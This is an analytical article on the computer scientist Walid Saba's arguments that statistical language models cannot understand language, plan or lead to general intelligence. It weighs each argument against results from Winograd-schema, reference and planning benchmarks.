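# Walid Saba on claims of artificial general intelligence and AI existential risk

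## Saba's background and his 2021 argument against language models

Walid Saba is a computer scientist who works on language and logic. He received his doctorate from Carleton University in 1999, worked at AT&T Bell Labs and IBM, among other places, and spent seven years in academia. He co-founded the company Klangoo, worked on conversational agents at Astound.ai, and then founded Ontologik, where he was principal scientist in 2021. By March 2022 he was a senior scientist at Sorcero. The notes to that month's Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode, *#68 DR. WALID SABA 2.0* (2022), describe him as perhaps the most outspoken critic of attempts to solve language understanding with large statistical models. He later joined the Institute for Experiential AI at Northeastern University, his last confirmed post and the address given on his *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024).

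Saba criticises large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic, that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers often train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some people in the field see LLMs as the first step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, published on BLOG@CACM, Saba defines AGI as intelligence at or above the human level. He considers talk of imminent AGI a fantasy.

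An old division in AI lies behind this. Symbolic AI stores explicit concepts, variables and rules and reasons over them. A symbolic program might contain the statement that a suitcase is a kind of container and the rule that a thing does not fit into a container smaller than itself, and a person can open the program and read both. Subsymbolic AI, which includes neural networks, has no such entries. Its knowledge is spread over many numerical weights, and Saba (2023) complains in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* that none of them means anything on its own. He wants language systems to use explicit concepts again.

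### Processing and understanding

In August 2021 the online magazine The Gradient published Saba's essay *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*. Saba wrote that machine learning is "not even relevant" to understanding language, and that any one of his three arguments was enough to end the attempt to use it for that purpose. Two years later he credited LLMs with an obvious jump in ability, but nothing in the 2021 essay suggests that view.

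Saba acknowledged that the symbolic approach had not succeeded. By his account, it dominated for three decades without producing a language system that scaled. In the early 1990s, researchers turned to statistics as a stopgap to solve the easier problems, which they called the low-hanging fruit. Saba thinks the trouble began when their successors mistook the stopgap for a theory of how language works.

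His argument depends on a distinction between processing language and understanding it. Processing includes summarising a text, extracting its topics and grouping similar documents. No summary is objectively the only correct one, so a roughly right result is good enough. Such tasks suit machine learning, whose theory concerns learners that are "probably approximately correct", meaning that they very likely have a low error rate. Saba holds that understanding can't be approximate in this way, because the speaker had one thought in mind and the listener either recovers it or doesn't.

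Saba gives the example of asking a database whether there is a retired BBC reporter who was "based in an East European country during the Cold War". A program has to interpret "retired BBC reporter" as the set of people who reported for the BBC and have since retired, then narrow that set by place and time. It has to attach "during the Cold War" to the posting, even though a phrase in the same position, such as "with membership in the Warsaw Pact", would attach to the country. It also has to accept any such reporter in any such country. A mistake at any of these points produces a query that returns the wrong people.

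This distinction is useful because it picks out tasks with a checkable answer, but it is a weaker objection to statistical methods than Saba wants. A guarantee of approximate correctness concerns a learner's error rate over many cases, and a system with a small error rate may still translate this particular question exactly right. People also misattach phrases occasionally, and nobody concludes that they never understand a sentence.

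According to Saba, understanding is hard because of the "missing text phenomenon". To save effort, speakers leave out whatever they can assume the listener knows, and the listener has to put it back. *On the Winograd Schema* (Saba, 2018), an earlier and more technical paper, collects examples. Someone who says that John enjoyed the book leaves out "reading". A waiter who reports that the omelet wants another beer means the person eating the omelet. If Dave wants to be a guitarist because he thinks "it is a great instrument", then "it" is a guitar, although the sentence mentions only a guitarist. A five-year-old fills these gaps without noticing them, but Saba argues that machines can't because they lack the knowledge that people share.

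### Learning as compression

Saba bases what he calls a formal proof on the missing text. It starts from a 2016 mathematical result by Ofir David, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff that a problem is learnable if and only if its data are compressible. Learning compresses data by finding one general rule that covers many cases. Saba argues that everyday speech is already compressed, because speakers leave out shared knowledge, and that understanding it means expanding it again. He concludes that machine learning and language understanding work in opposite directions and are therefore "contradictory". In the 2018 paper he had argued more bluntly from the same premises that ordinary language is optimally compressed, so it cannot be compressed further and therefore cannot be learned.

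The argument uses "compression" in two senses. In the theorem, it applies to a set of training examples: a learner can keep only a few of them and reconstruct from those a rule that gets the rest right, or nearly right. In the missing text phenomenon, it applies to a single utterance, which is short because speaker and listener share a background. The two are compatible, since a million terse sentences can be highly redundant as a collection when many of them rely on the same omitted facts.

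Compression and decompression are also compatible. Two merchants who share a codebook can send each other one-word telegrams. An outsider with a single telegram can't interpret it, but an outsider with a large archive of telegrams, letters and invoices could work out much of the codebook and then expand new telegrams. A language model's training text is like that archive. To predict it well with a limited number of weights, a model has to store regularities that hold across many texts, such as the fact that customers eat omelets and order beer. A listener needs these regularities to make sense of the waiter's remark.

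New Savanna's *An interesting formal argument on why machine learning will never be able …* (2021), a blog post published within two days of Saba's argument, largely welcomes his reasoning but points to a gap in it. The post suggests that information missing from one text may appear in another text in a massive collection, though it leaves open whether a model would then have that information in usable form. The blogger had tried GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, on a Jerry Seinfeld routine. The model produced relevant information that the routine did not contain, but it also made some hilarious mistakes.

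Saba has a possible reply. He says that people all tend to leave out the same things, and if everyone always omitted a fact, no amount of text would supply it. Some common knowledge may be like that, but much of it is stated somewhere, in children's books, manuals and quarrels, and much of the rest is reflected indirectly in what people write. Hardly anyone writes that big things don't fit into small bags, but people often write that they had to fetch a bigger bag. How much a model can learn from such indirect evidence is an empirical question that the theorem about learnability does not answer.

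### The trophy and the suitcase

Saba's next argument is based on the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small." Here "it" refers to the suitcase, but if "small" is changed to "big", "it" refers to the trophy. Pairs like this are called Winograd schemas, after an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed them as a test of machine understanding because he thought that working out what the pronoun refers to requires common sense.

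Saba says that opposites such as "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts with equal probability. The two versions of the sentence are therefore statistically equivalent, although they mean quite different things, so he concludes that statistics "cannot model (not even approximate) semantics".

The inference fails even if we grant him the equal frequencies. Suppose a collection holds 100 remarks about objects that did not fit, each of which spells out what was too small or too big. The counts are invented:

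| | the suitcase | the trophy | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| was too small | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| was too big | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

"Small" and "big" are equally common here, and so are the two nouns, so word counts alone don't help. The useful information is in how the words combine, and a system that predicts words from the words around them learns from those combinations. Saba himself had described the relevant comparison in 2018, which was to replace "it" with each noun and see which sentence is more probable in a large body of text. At that time, he objected to the resources this would require.

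Saba's argument depends on his estimate of how many examples a system would need. He argues that a data-driven system has no hierarchy of types that groups bags, suitcases and briefcases as containers, so it must see examples of each separately. Small changes in wording multiply the cases, since replacing "because" with "although" can reverse the answer. From "a rough calculation", which he does not show, he estimates about 40,000,000 variations of this one pattern. *NL Is Not NLP++* also gives a figure above 40 million, while the 2018 paper gives hundreds of millions.

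Any such figure depends on the assumption that what a system learns about suitcases does not help it with bags. In neural networks it does help, because they represent words as vectors (lists of numbers), and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Much of what holds for one word therefore carries over to the others. Saba does have a point, because "small" and "big" also appear in similar contexts, and a model has to learn to tell them apart by finer cues. Training may or may not overcome this difficulty, so the difficulty does not prove impossibility.

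By the time Saba published the essay, language models had been tested on a standard set of 273 such sentences, on which guessing scores 50%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collects the results. In 2018 a rule-based system became the first to beat chance on the whole set, with 57.1%. A neural language model using the substitution method that Saba had criticised reached 63.7% the same year, and at that point his scepticism looked reasonable. But in 2019 RoBERTa, a language model with extra training on pronoun problems from a collection named WinoGrande, scored 90.1%, and in 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3% without such extra training. People score roughly 92% to 96% on most sets of this kind.

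WinoGrande's full training set has 40,938 examples, about a thousandth of Saba's 40 million, and they cover many situations besides luggage. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since RoBERTa had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, and GPT-3 on about half a trillion words. Still, it is hard to believe that either model's training text included 40 million variations on things not fitting into other things. The scores are now old (the newest in the survey is from 2021), but even then the best systems scored nearly as well as people.

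Kocijan and his co-authors conclude that the test failed as a measure of common sense, because machines could resolve the pronouns without showing that they had much of it. The co-authors include Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original schemas, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of neural networks. They report that simple word association is enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. They also cite Elazar and colleagues, who attributed part of the apparent progress to lax scoring, flaws in the test sets and leakage from the training text, and found that performance dropped significantly once they corrected for these. That work covered systems with task-specific training, not models like GPT-3. Systems that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation for it.

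Saba could welcome that verdict, but accepting it would weaken his 2021 argument. He claimed in his essay that statistical systems could not feasibly learn to resolve sentences like the one about the trophy, and he was wrong. If he now says that getting the pronoun right was never proof of understanding, he can no longer use the sentence as evidence or appeal to the four-year-old who gets it right.

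In March 2022, according to the notes from Machine Learning Street Talk, Saba was still comparing the use of LLMs to memorising infinity with a large hashtable, which returns an item only if someone has stored it. Test sentences can leak into training data, so it is hard to know how many were new to the models. But a pure lookup table would do no better than chance on any new ones.

### Aristotle and the tutor of Alexander

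The remaining argument comes from logic. An expression has an extension, which is the thing it refers to, and an intension, the properties by which it presents that thing. "16" and "the square root of 256" have the same extension but different intensions, because one is a plain numeral and the other involves an operation. The difference matters in language, though it rarely does in engineering. Suppose you saw Mary teaching her little brother, who has probably never heard of square roots, that 7 + 9 = 16. It does not follow that you saw her teaching him that 7 + 9 is the square root of 256.

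Saba makes the same point with Aristotle, who was the tutor of Alexander the Great. A pupil may wonder whether Aristotle was the tutor of Alexander, but if "Aristotle" replaces "the tutor of Alexander", the pupil is wondering whether Aristotle was Aristotle. Such cases are common in everyday talk about what people believe, want, teach or doubt. Saba argues that neural networks work only on numbers and so have access only to values. In his view, this makes them "purely extensional" and unable to represent the difference between such expressions.

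But the numbers inside a language model first represent words, not Aristotle the man. "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" are different strings that appear in different contexts, and a model gives them different vectors. If anything, the model has the reverse of the problem Saba describes, because it starts with two distinct representations and has to learn from text that they refer to one person. Using numbers can't be the obstacle either, because a symbolic program on a digital computer also stores its symbols as numbers.

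Saba gave a better version of the objection in 2023. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and the sum does not preserve its parts. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could produce an output of 0.87, for example, whereas a symbolic system can keep a tree that records how it built up an expression. This is a serious worry about explaining what a network did. It is weaker as an argument about intension, because an LLM carries a separate vector for each piece of the text through its layers instead of reducing a sentence to one number, and the original wording stays available to it throughout.

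A model could have different vectors for two expressions that refer to the same person and still misjudge when one can replace the other. A competent speaker accepts replacing "Aristotle" with another expression for him in "Aristotle was born in Stagira", but not in a report of what a pupil wonders. One can test whether a model makes this distinction by asking it, as Saba began to do once chatbots were available.

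## How his view changed around ChatGPT, and his tests of language understanding

In March 2022 Saba was still comparing LLMs to a lookup table, but by the end of the year he had partly changed his mind. The contents list of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why machines will never rule the world* (2022), a podcast episode released on 16 December, shows a sixteen-minute section on his "change of heart" about LLMs and about sceptics such as Gary Marcus. According to the episode notes, he admired how much these systems had learned about language from text alone, and argued that no team could have programmed the same competence by hand, even one with the logician Richard Montague, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, and a thousand bright engineers.

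The notes don't show whether ChatGPT caused the change. OpenAI had released the chatbot sixteen days earlier, but the notes give no recording date and mention only recent developments in LLMs. He may already have changed his mind because of models available earlier in 2022.

### What he gave up and what he kept

Saba set out the new position in several papers in 2023, after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4. In *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs* (Saba, 2023), he calls LLMs a theoretical as well as a computational milestone. He says they have mastered syntax, "quite a bit of semantics", and a good deal of common sense. The paper does not include his 2021 proof that machine learning could not understand language.

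He also turned against two philosophical critics of AI. Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers would never know what is relevant in a given situation, and Saba answers that GPT-4 plainly gives relevant replies. John Searle had imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Saba thinks Searle missed how much meaning comes with syntax. He supports this by saying that every meaningful sentence is grammatical, even though some grammatical sentences are meaningless.

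A tourist who asks "Where station?" and gets directions is a counterexample to that last claim. Besides, Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so good answers from GPT-4 can't refute him. They do count against Dreyfus, who made a prediction about what computers would be able to do.

Saba kept most of his other objections, including that neural networks are purely extensional, that nobody can explain their outputs, and that LLMs treat true and false text alike. He also denied that LLMs are models of language, arguing that a scientific model, such as the equation *F* = *ma*, explains something, whereas an LLM only captures statistical regularities in what people write. The distinction is fair, but it concerns what linguists can learn from an LLM. It doesn't show that LLMs can't understand language, since most native speakers understand each other without being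 able to explain their grammar.

One of his supporting arguments is weaker, because words can follow one another in far too many ways for a network to memorise them all. Saba cites a remark by the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that the networks that work well are about as large as their training data. If a network needs roughly one weight for every word or word fragment it reads, Saba reasons, it may simply be memorising all the possible sequences of words. But a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only one in a billion billion of these made sense, a trillion would remain, twice the 500 billion weights he mentions.

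The new position also gave Saba an explanation for the failure of symbolic AI. Its builders had worked top-down, starting from a general theory of language or of the world and programming its consequences. In his view, nobody had established any principles to start from. Lynch (2023), in *EAI Researcher*, a profile for Saba's institute at Northeastern, quotes him as saying that anybody who works this way is "playing God". LLMs got further because they work bottom-up, from large amounts of usage, which Saba calls reverse engineering of language. This view sets him apart from Marcus and the linguist Noam Chomsky, though he still shares their belief that the mind has a conceptual structure that experience does not supply.

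He argues for that structure on the grounds that if people learned everything from experience, those with different experiences could learn different things, yet nobody is free to learn a different formula for the circumference of a circle. But people can learn the same thing from different experiences, as a wheelwright and a potter will when they measure different circles and find the same ratio of circumference to diameter.

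### A symbolic version of the same method

If LLMs owe their success to working from how language is used, Saba sees no reason to keep the neural network. He wants to use the same strategy to build a system of explicit concepts. The idea comes from the philosopher Fred Sommers, who proposed in 1963 that we can find a word's meaning by listing everything that can sensibly be said of it. For example, it makes sense to call an apple delicious, even if that is false, but not to call Thursday delicious.

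Saba turns this into a procedure with four steps. One takes a list of concepts and a list of properties, and decides for every pair whether the property can sensibly be said of the concept. One then collects, for each property, the set of concepts it applies to. Finally, one compares the sets. If one set lies wholly inside another, its members form a narrower type. Saba (2023), in *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models*, uses a car, a computer and a couch as examples. With an apple and a Thursday added, the judgements might look like this:

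| | heavy | assembled | switched off | delicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | yes | yes | yes | no |
| computer | yes | yes | yes | no |
| couch | yes | yes | no | no |
| apple | yes | no | no | yes |
| Thursday | no | no | no | no |

The things one can switch off (car, computer) are a subset of the things one can assemble (car, computer, couch), which are a subset of the things that can be heavy (all but Thursday). These subsets form a small tree, with machines under artefacts and artefacts under physical objects. A separate branch under physical objects, which one might label food, contains the apple. The category of machines comes from the subsets, so nobody had to assume it in advance.

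Saba shows how such a tree could help a system interpret the waiter's remark that the loud omelet wants a beer. The system requires the subject of "want" to be a person, and an omelet is not a kind of person. It therefore searches for the most salient relation between people and omelets, finds that people eat food and that an omelet is food, and concludes that the person eating the omelet wants a beer. Saba wants a reader to be able to check every step in this way.

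The main difficulty is deciding which relation is "most salient". People also cook, order and serve omelets, and in a cookery class, "the burnt omelet wants another try" refers to the person who made it. Saba does not explain how the system would choose the right relation for the setting, and a fixed ranking can't do it.

The step where someone judges what is sensible has a similar problem. People speak of heavy traffic, a heavy silence and delicious irony. Counting these phrases as sensible would make silence a physical object and irony a food. Leaving them out requires someone to recognise that they are figurative, which takes much of the knowledge the procedure was supposed to reveal.

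In practice, Saba gets many of these judgements from an LLM. He gives GPT-4 a sentence with a gap, such as "Das Kapital was a very [MASK] book", and asks for 25 plausible words to fill it. He admits that this is ironic. Using GPT-4 this way also undercuts his 2021 claim that a data-driven system has no hierarchy of types. If GPT-4's answers are good enough to build the hierarchy from, GPT-4 has already learned much of what the hierarchy contains, though in a form nobody can read.

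In the 2023 papers, Saba also explains how to measure the similarity of two concepts. Each property has a weight between 0 and 1 for how typical it is, and the similarity on a shared property is 1 minus the difference between the weights. In his example, "book" has 0.75 for popularity and 0.73 for controversy, while "publication" has 0.72 and 0.71. The similarities are 0.97 and 0.98, which average 0.975. But the formula compares only the properties that both concepts have. If "politician" had the same two weights as "book", the two would score 1 on these properties, although a politician can be married and a book can't. In a draft last updated in May 2024, Saba suggests standard measures that avoid this by lowering the score when only one concept has a property.

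None of these papers presents a working system at scale. The introduction to the May 2024 draft says the symbolic method will beat existing word vectors on a well-known word-similarity test, but the draft reports no figures and describes the work as at an early stage. In the Institute for Experiential AI's *What Are Large Language Models?* (2024), a set of written answers from that April, someone asked Saba how many years it would take to get LLMs based on symbolic reasoning. He replied that he hoped it would not take long, since he was working on that problem.

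### The 2024 tests

In *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, published in July, Saba (2024) argued that people had been testing LLMs the wrong way, because models built to generate text will always produce text that looks impressive. He proposed giving a model a short text and asking questions about it instead. His tone was cooler than in the previous year, and he now credited LLMs with no more than "very superficial inferences" that they owed to memorising huge amounts of text.

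The paper appears to be his latest on the subject, and no statement by him from 2025 or 2026 was found. It is unfinished, and the section headed "LLMs Can Help Us Get There", where one might expect the link to his symbolic proposal, contains only "To be written".

Saba presents 31 examples, one of which appears twice, and judges the model wrong in all of them. He does not name the model or say how many prompts he tried, and he gives no overall score or human baseline. In the May draft he had written that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 did best among several models on similar questions, but that does not establish which model gave the July answers. The examples therefore show that some model gave these answers at least once, but not how often it would do so or whether people would give the answers Saba expects.

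#### Madrid and the capital of Spain

Saba used several versions of this item. In September 2023 he told the model that Madrid is the capital of Spain and asked whether one expression could replace the other in "John thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain". The model said yes and produced "John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid". This replaces John's sensible belief about history with an absurd one, which is the mistake that Saba's argument about intension predicts.

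The version from July 2024 is less convincing. Mary has told her friends something about Madrid, and the model infers that she has told them something about the capital of Spain. Saba calls this wrong because Mary might not know that Madrid is the capital. Suppose, though, that a girl tells her class about the man next door, who is secretly a bank robber. The police can truthfully say that she told the class about a bank robber, because they are using their own description of him. Philosophers call this the *de re* reading of the report, while the *de dicto* reading keeps to how the original speaker thinks of the thing described. On the *de re* reading, the model's inference about Mary is correct. Saba lists this distinction among the topics for later tests, but his examples already depend on it.

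The same problem affects some of his examples about knowledge. In one, John knows Maria, and Maria is a talented dancer. Most people would say that John knows a dancer, but Saba says that we can't conclude that John "(is aware that he actually) knows a dancer". The words in brackets change the question from whether John knows a dancer to whether he is aware of knowing one.

#### Barcelona

Copredication means using one word for several kinds of thing at once. In one of Saba's examples, a massive red book on the top shelf is by Tolstoy. "Book" here refers both to the physical object on the shelf and to the text Tolstoy wrote, which has many other copies.

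In 2023 Saba asked a model to list all the entities mentioned in a sentence, with their types. The sentence described the city of Barcelona celebrating a win over Real Madrid on a Sunday, the day before it was due to vote on independence. The model listed the city as a geographic location, then Sunday, Real Madrid and independence. Saba objected that the model had left out the football club that won and the citizens who celebrated and were going to vote. He reports the same failure on his July 2024 item, which also uses Barcelona as a city, a team and a population.

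He has a practical reason for wanting all three. If a program turns the text into a database and records that a geographic location beat Real Madrid, a later search for football clubs that beat Real Madrid will miss Barcelona. But the task was to name the entities mentioned, and a person might reasonably write down Barcelona once. Whether the word refers to three things is also debatable. In a 2017 article that Saba cites, David Liebesman and Ofra Magidor argue that one thing can have properties of different kinds, so that a physical book can be informative because of the text it contains. A fairer test would be to ask the model who played in the match and who was going to vote. If it answered that streets and buildings did, that would show it had misunderstood the sentence.

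#### The newspaper that fired a columnist

In another example from 2023, Saba gave the model a passage whose speaker has stopped reading the newspaper on the table, once a favourite, because "it fired my favorite columnist". He asked what "it" refers to. The model answered "the newspaper on the table in front of me", and added that this specific newspaper had stopped being the speaker's favourite because it had fired the columnist. Saba counts this as clearly wrong, since a physical copy of a newspaper can't fire anyone.

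The model's answer is correct if the question is about which earlier phrase the pronoun refers to, and its explanation also described the events correctly. But Saba wanted to know what kind of thing did the firing.

He came closer to asking it in 2024, with a sentence about a speaker who threw away the newspaper he was reading because "they" had fired his favourite columnist. In the May draft Saba asked several models for the entities and relations in this sentence and had them draw a graph. All the graphs showed the physical newspaper doing the firing. That is better evidence of confusion, but it is hard to say what the one correct graph would be. In 2023 Saba himself attributed the firing to a group of people in the organisation, in May 2024 to the editorial board, and in July to the board or management.

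#### The other items

Saba's own standard makes these doubts more serious. In 2023 he argued that a proper test of understanding leaves "zero degrees of freedom", as translating a question into a database query does. Many of his items leave more. For example, he denies that a gift can be generous or a talk informed, because only people have these qualities, yet English speakers routinely talk about generous portions and informed opinions. In another July example, he decides that students were asking their teachers about animals because this is "much more likely" than the reverse. He is probably right, but in 2021 he had insisted that understanding is not a matter of approximation, and statistical systems work by picking the more likely reading.

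Some of the failures are hard to excuse. When told to "put the book on the table in the briefcase", a model said that the table was inside the briefcase. In another item, two people met on holiday in Paris and became friends, and one of them now hopes to relive "those beautiful two weeks". When asked how long they had spent in Paris, GPT-4 said that the text did not mention it. In an example from the May 2024 draft, Olga is a client, and Devon knows that every client is a student. The models concluded that Devon knows Olga is a student, although nothing in the text suggests that he knows she is a client. Most careful readers would agree on the answers to these questions, and several hundred like them would make a good test if someone put them to both models and people.

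Saba concluded from such cases in 2023 that LLMs will always fail in these contexts, regardless of their scale or the details of the network. A list of failures can't establish that, so the claim depends on the argument that neural networks are purely extensional.

### A later test of sense and reference

Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, tested both sides of the distinction using descriptions of six people who were one another's friends, enemies, parents and children. In the extensional task, the model had to work out who "Amber's parent's friend" was. In the intensional task, it had to write the phrase's meaning as a formula, friend(parent(amber)). Five models answered 1,280 questions each, and 32 people answered a smaller set with only the shortest phrases.

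The models wrote the correct formula 95.0% of the time but found the right person only 79.8% of the time. People did better at finding the person (82.8%) than at the formula (71.1%). The totals for people and models are not comparable, because only the models had to handle the longer phrases, but the opposite patterns also appeared on the short phrases alone.

Evelo and colleagues use "intensional" more narrowly than Saba does. He asks whether a model can identify when two expressions for the same thing are interchangeable in a report of what someone believes or says, which they did not test. A model could write perfect formulas and still turn John's belief about Madrid into nonsense. The results still fit badly with the claim that neural networks have access only to values. A purely extensional system should be good at finding the person and bad at representing how the phrase picks that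 person out, but these models were bad at the first and good at the second.

To check whether the models were only rearranging the words of the question, the researchers included a version in which arbitrary letters stood for the names and relations, so that the answer looked like x(k(h)). Their averages imply that the models still got about 93% of these formulas right, compared with 53% for people. The models did much worse at finding the right person in this version, at 66.1%.

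Evelo and colleagues attribute the models' weakness to being trained on words without the things the words refer to. Saba's diagnosis is almost the reverse, since he thinks neural networks have the referents and lack the senses. The study also compared one model with a version further trained to reason step by step, and the extra training considerably narrowed the gap between the two tasks. The researchers caution that they compared only one pair of models, but they take the result as a sign that the weakness is a specific problem developers can address rather than a limit of the architecture.

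## His 2024 case that general intelligence is not near

Saba broadened his criticism from language to AI as a whole in an essay for BLOG@CACM, the blog of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He argues against four beliefs that he calls fantasies: that AI will soon replace programmers, that researchers are making progress in explaining what neural networks do, that LLMs are the first step towards AGI, and that LLMs understand language. The essay is undated, but Saba mentions Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, and the essay was online by that November.

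His points about explanation and language in the essay largely repeat his papers. He adds arguments that neural networks cannot plan and that no machine will ever take over programming.

The best-known research paper on the other side is Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues published in March 2023 after testing GPT-4 extensively while OpenAI was still developing it. According to Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Bubeck also gave a talk on the study at MIT. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, Newport quotes him on what one might care about in an intelligent system, such as solving problems, thinking abstractly and grasping complex ideas.

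A model can do well by that standard and still have serious gaps. Saba's standard is stricter because he treats planning as a prerequisite for AGI. In his view, a system that cannot plan is not on the way to AGI, however well it does at other tasks. The two sides could therefore disagree about AGI even if they accepted all the same test results.

Saba is answering slogans such as "AGI is near" and the executives who repeat them, one of whom he addresses as "Mr. CEO". He does not name the Microsoft paper in the essay, in his two language papers of 2024 or in his answers for Northeastern that April. He also does not discuss emergent reasoning, the idea that models learn to reason as a by-product of learning to predict text. The word "emergent" occurs once in the essay, in a list of approaches to AI.

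### Similarity and identity

Saba's argument about AGI starts from the premise that neural networks lack explicit concepts. A network treats an object as a block if the pattern of numbers representing it is close enough to the patterns for other blocks. But things can only be similar in some respect, such as shape, and comparing their shapes makes sense only if "shape" is the same feature in both cases. If the features are themselves merely similar, they must be similar in some further respect, and so on without end. Saba credits this point to a 2023 paper by Jesse Lopes and traces it back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

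He concludes that networks lack "object identity", the ability to keep treating a thing as the same thing. Without it, he says, a system can't store a symbol, refer back to it or reason about every *x* of some kind. Planning requires all of this. For example, a robot that has moved block A must still identify it as A at the next step, and must keep track of the fact that block B hasn't moved. Since AGI requires planning, Saba thinks LLMs cannot lead to it.

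The regress may be a problem for a theory of what gives concepts their meaning, but it doesn't follow that a system built on similarity can't treat two things as the same. A computer's memory never holds exactly the same voltage twice, but the circuit counts every voltage above a threshold as a 1, and symbolic AI runs on such circuits. An LLM also receives text in discrete pieces, so if a problem mentions a block named b17, the name enters the network as the same pieces every time. One has to test whether the network can then keep track of b17 through a long plan.

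### The planning tests

Saba says that the most advanced LLMs failed two simple planning tasks that a child could solve, and that their plans were almost random. He also says that LLMs did so badly in a published study that random plans "would have scored higher".

The study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), tested models on problems with an initial state, a goal and a list of permitted actions. A program checked whether each proposed plan worked. In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to get the orange block onto the red one, moving one block at a time and never lifting a block with something on it. The shortest plan is to move the yellow block to the table, then put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4's plan worked, but it also moved the red block unnecessarily.

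GPT-4 did poorly. Given one worked example, it solved 206 of 600 block problems (34%) and 28 of 200 problems about delivering packages. It averaged about 12% across all the domains. Of 50 people who each tried one of the block problems, 39 succeeded. The researchers then renamed the actions without changing the logic of the problems, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The number GPT-4 solved without an example fell from 210 to 1. They took this as strong evidence that it was matching patterns instead of reasoning. So Saba had good grounds for saying that the LLMs of 2023 planned badly.

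But Valmeekam and colleagues did not find that random plans scored higher. They used random plans only in another experiment, as starting points for a conventional planner that repairs faulty plans. GPT-4's plans were often wrong, but they were closer to correct than random ones. On the block problems, the planner needed an average of 20.07 search steps to repair a random plan and 8.9 to repair one of GPT-4's. On the package problems, the averages were 144.39 and 51.3.

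In the four-block problem, someone choosing at random among legal moves would have two options at the first step and, along the successful route, three at each later step. They would therefore find the four-step plan on average once in 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 attempts. Even that low rate might be better than GPT-4's one success in 600 on the renamed problems, but nobody ran that comparison.

The results have changed a great deal since then. They were still mixed in mid-2025, when *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning? (2025)* compared nine LLMs with a conventional planner and found them promising, but not consistent enough to work without one. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) then tested newer models on 360 much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and later added a 2026 model to the paper. Their block problems had up to 477 blocks, compared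 with at most five in the 2023 study. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools. The table shows how many tasks each solved, first with ordinary names and then with every name replaced by a random string. Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planner that won its category in the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| | ordinary names | random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
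| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The column with random names matters most for Saba's argument. There, a model can't use what it knows about trucks or blocks, and it has to keep many arbitrarily named objects apart over long plans. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure, so similar problems in its training data may have helped. It never recognised the other four, yet its total on those fell only from 141 to 134 with random names.

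If Saba is right about how networks work internally, newer models can probably do this partly because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that writes down where each block is after every move can look the names up in its own text, so the text would supply symbols even if the network had none of its own.

Corrêa and colleagues also report limits of the LLMs, which need vast computing resources, while conventional planners typically take seconds on a single processor core. Conventional planners are also still decisively better at finding the shortest plan. Gemini solved only 16 of 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, against 34 for the best conventional planner in the comparison.

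Such tests also differ from everyday planning in that they state exactly what each action changes, and everything else stays the same. In ordinary life, someone has to work out which consequences matter, which is close to what AI researchers call the frame problem. Saba says that AGI would have to solve this problem, and the tests do not show whether LLMs can. But his claim that LLMs could not even attempt planning tasks is no longer tenable.

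### The halting problem

Saba intends his argument about programming to be stronger, because he says it holds regardless of the state of the art. In his words, the claim that AI will replace programmers "can never be true, never!"

Saba imagines an AI that devises an algorithm A to solve a problem P. To check that A works, the AI must run it with a test program, T1. If the test keeps running, the AI can't determine whether A or T1 is at fault, or whether either will ever finish. It could write T2 to test T1, but T2 might not finish either, and T3 would have the same trouble. Saba identifies this with the halting problem and concludes that we can never automate writing or testing programs.

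The halting problem is to find one procedure that decides, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Suppose there were one, called H. We could then write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D loops forever if H determines that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H determined, so H is wrong.

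The theorem rules out a procedure that works for *every* program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program stops. Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest whole number that divides two others, is an easy example. One divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18 the steps are:

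48 = 2 × 18 + 12  
18 = 1 × 12 + 6  
12 = 2 × 6 + 0

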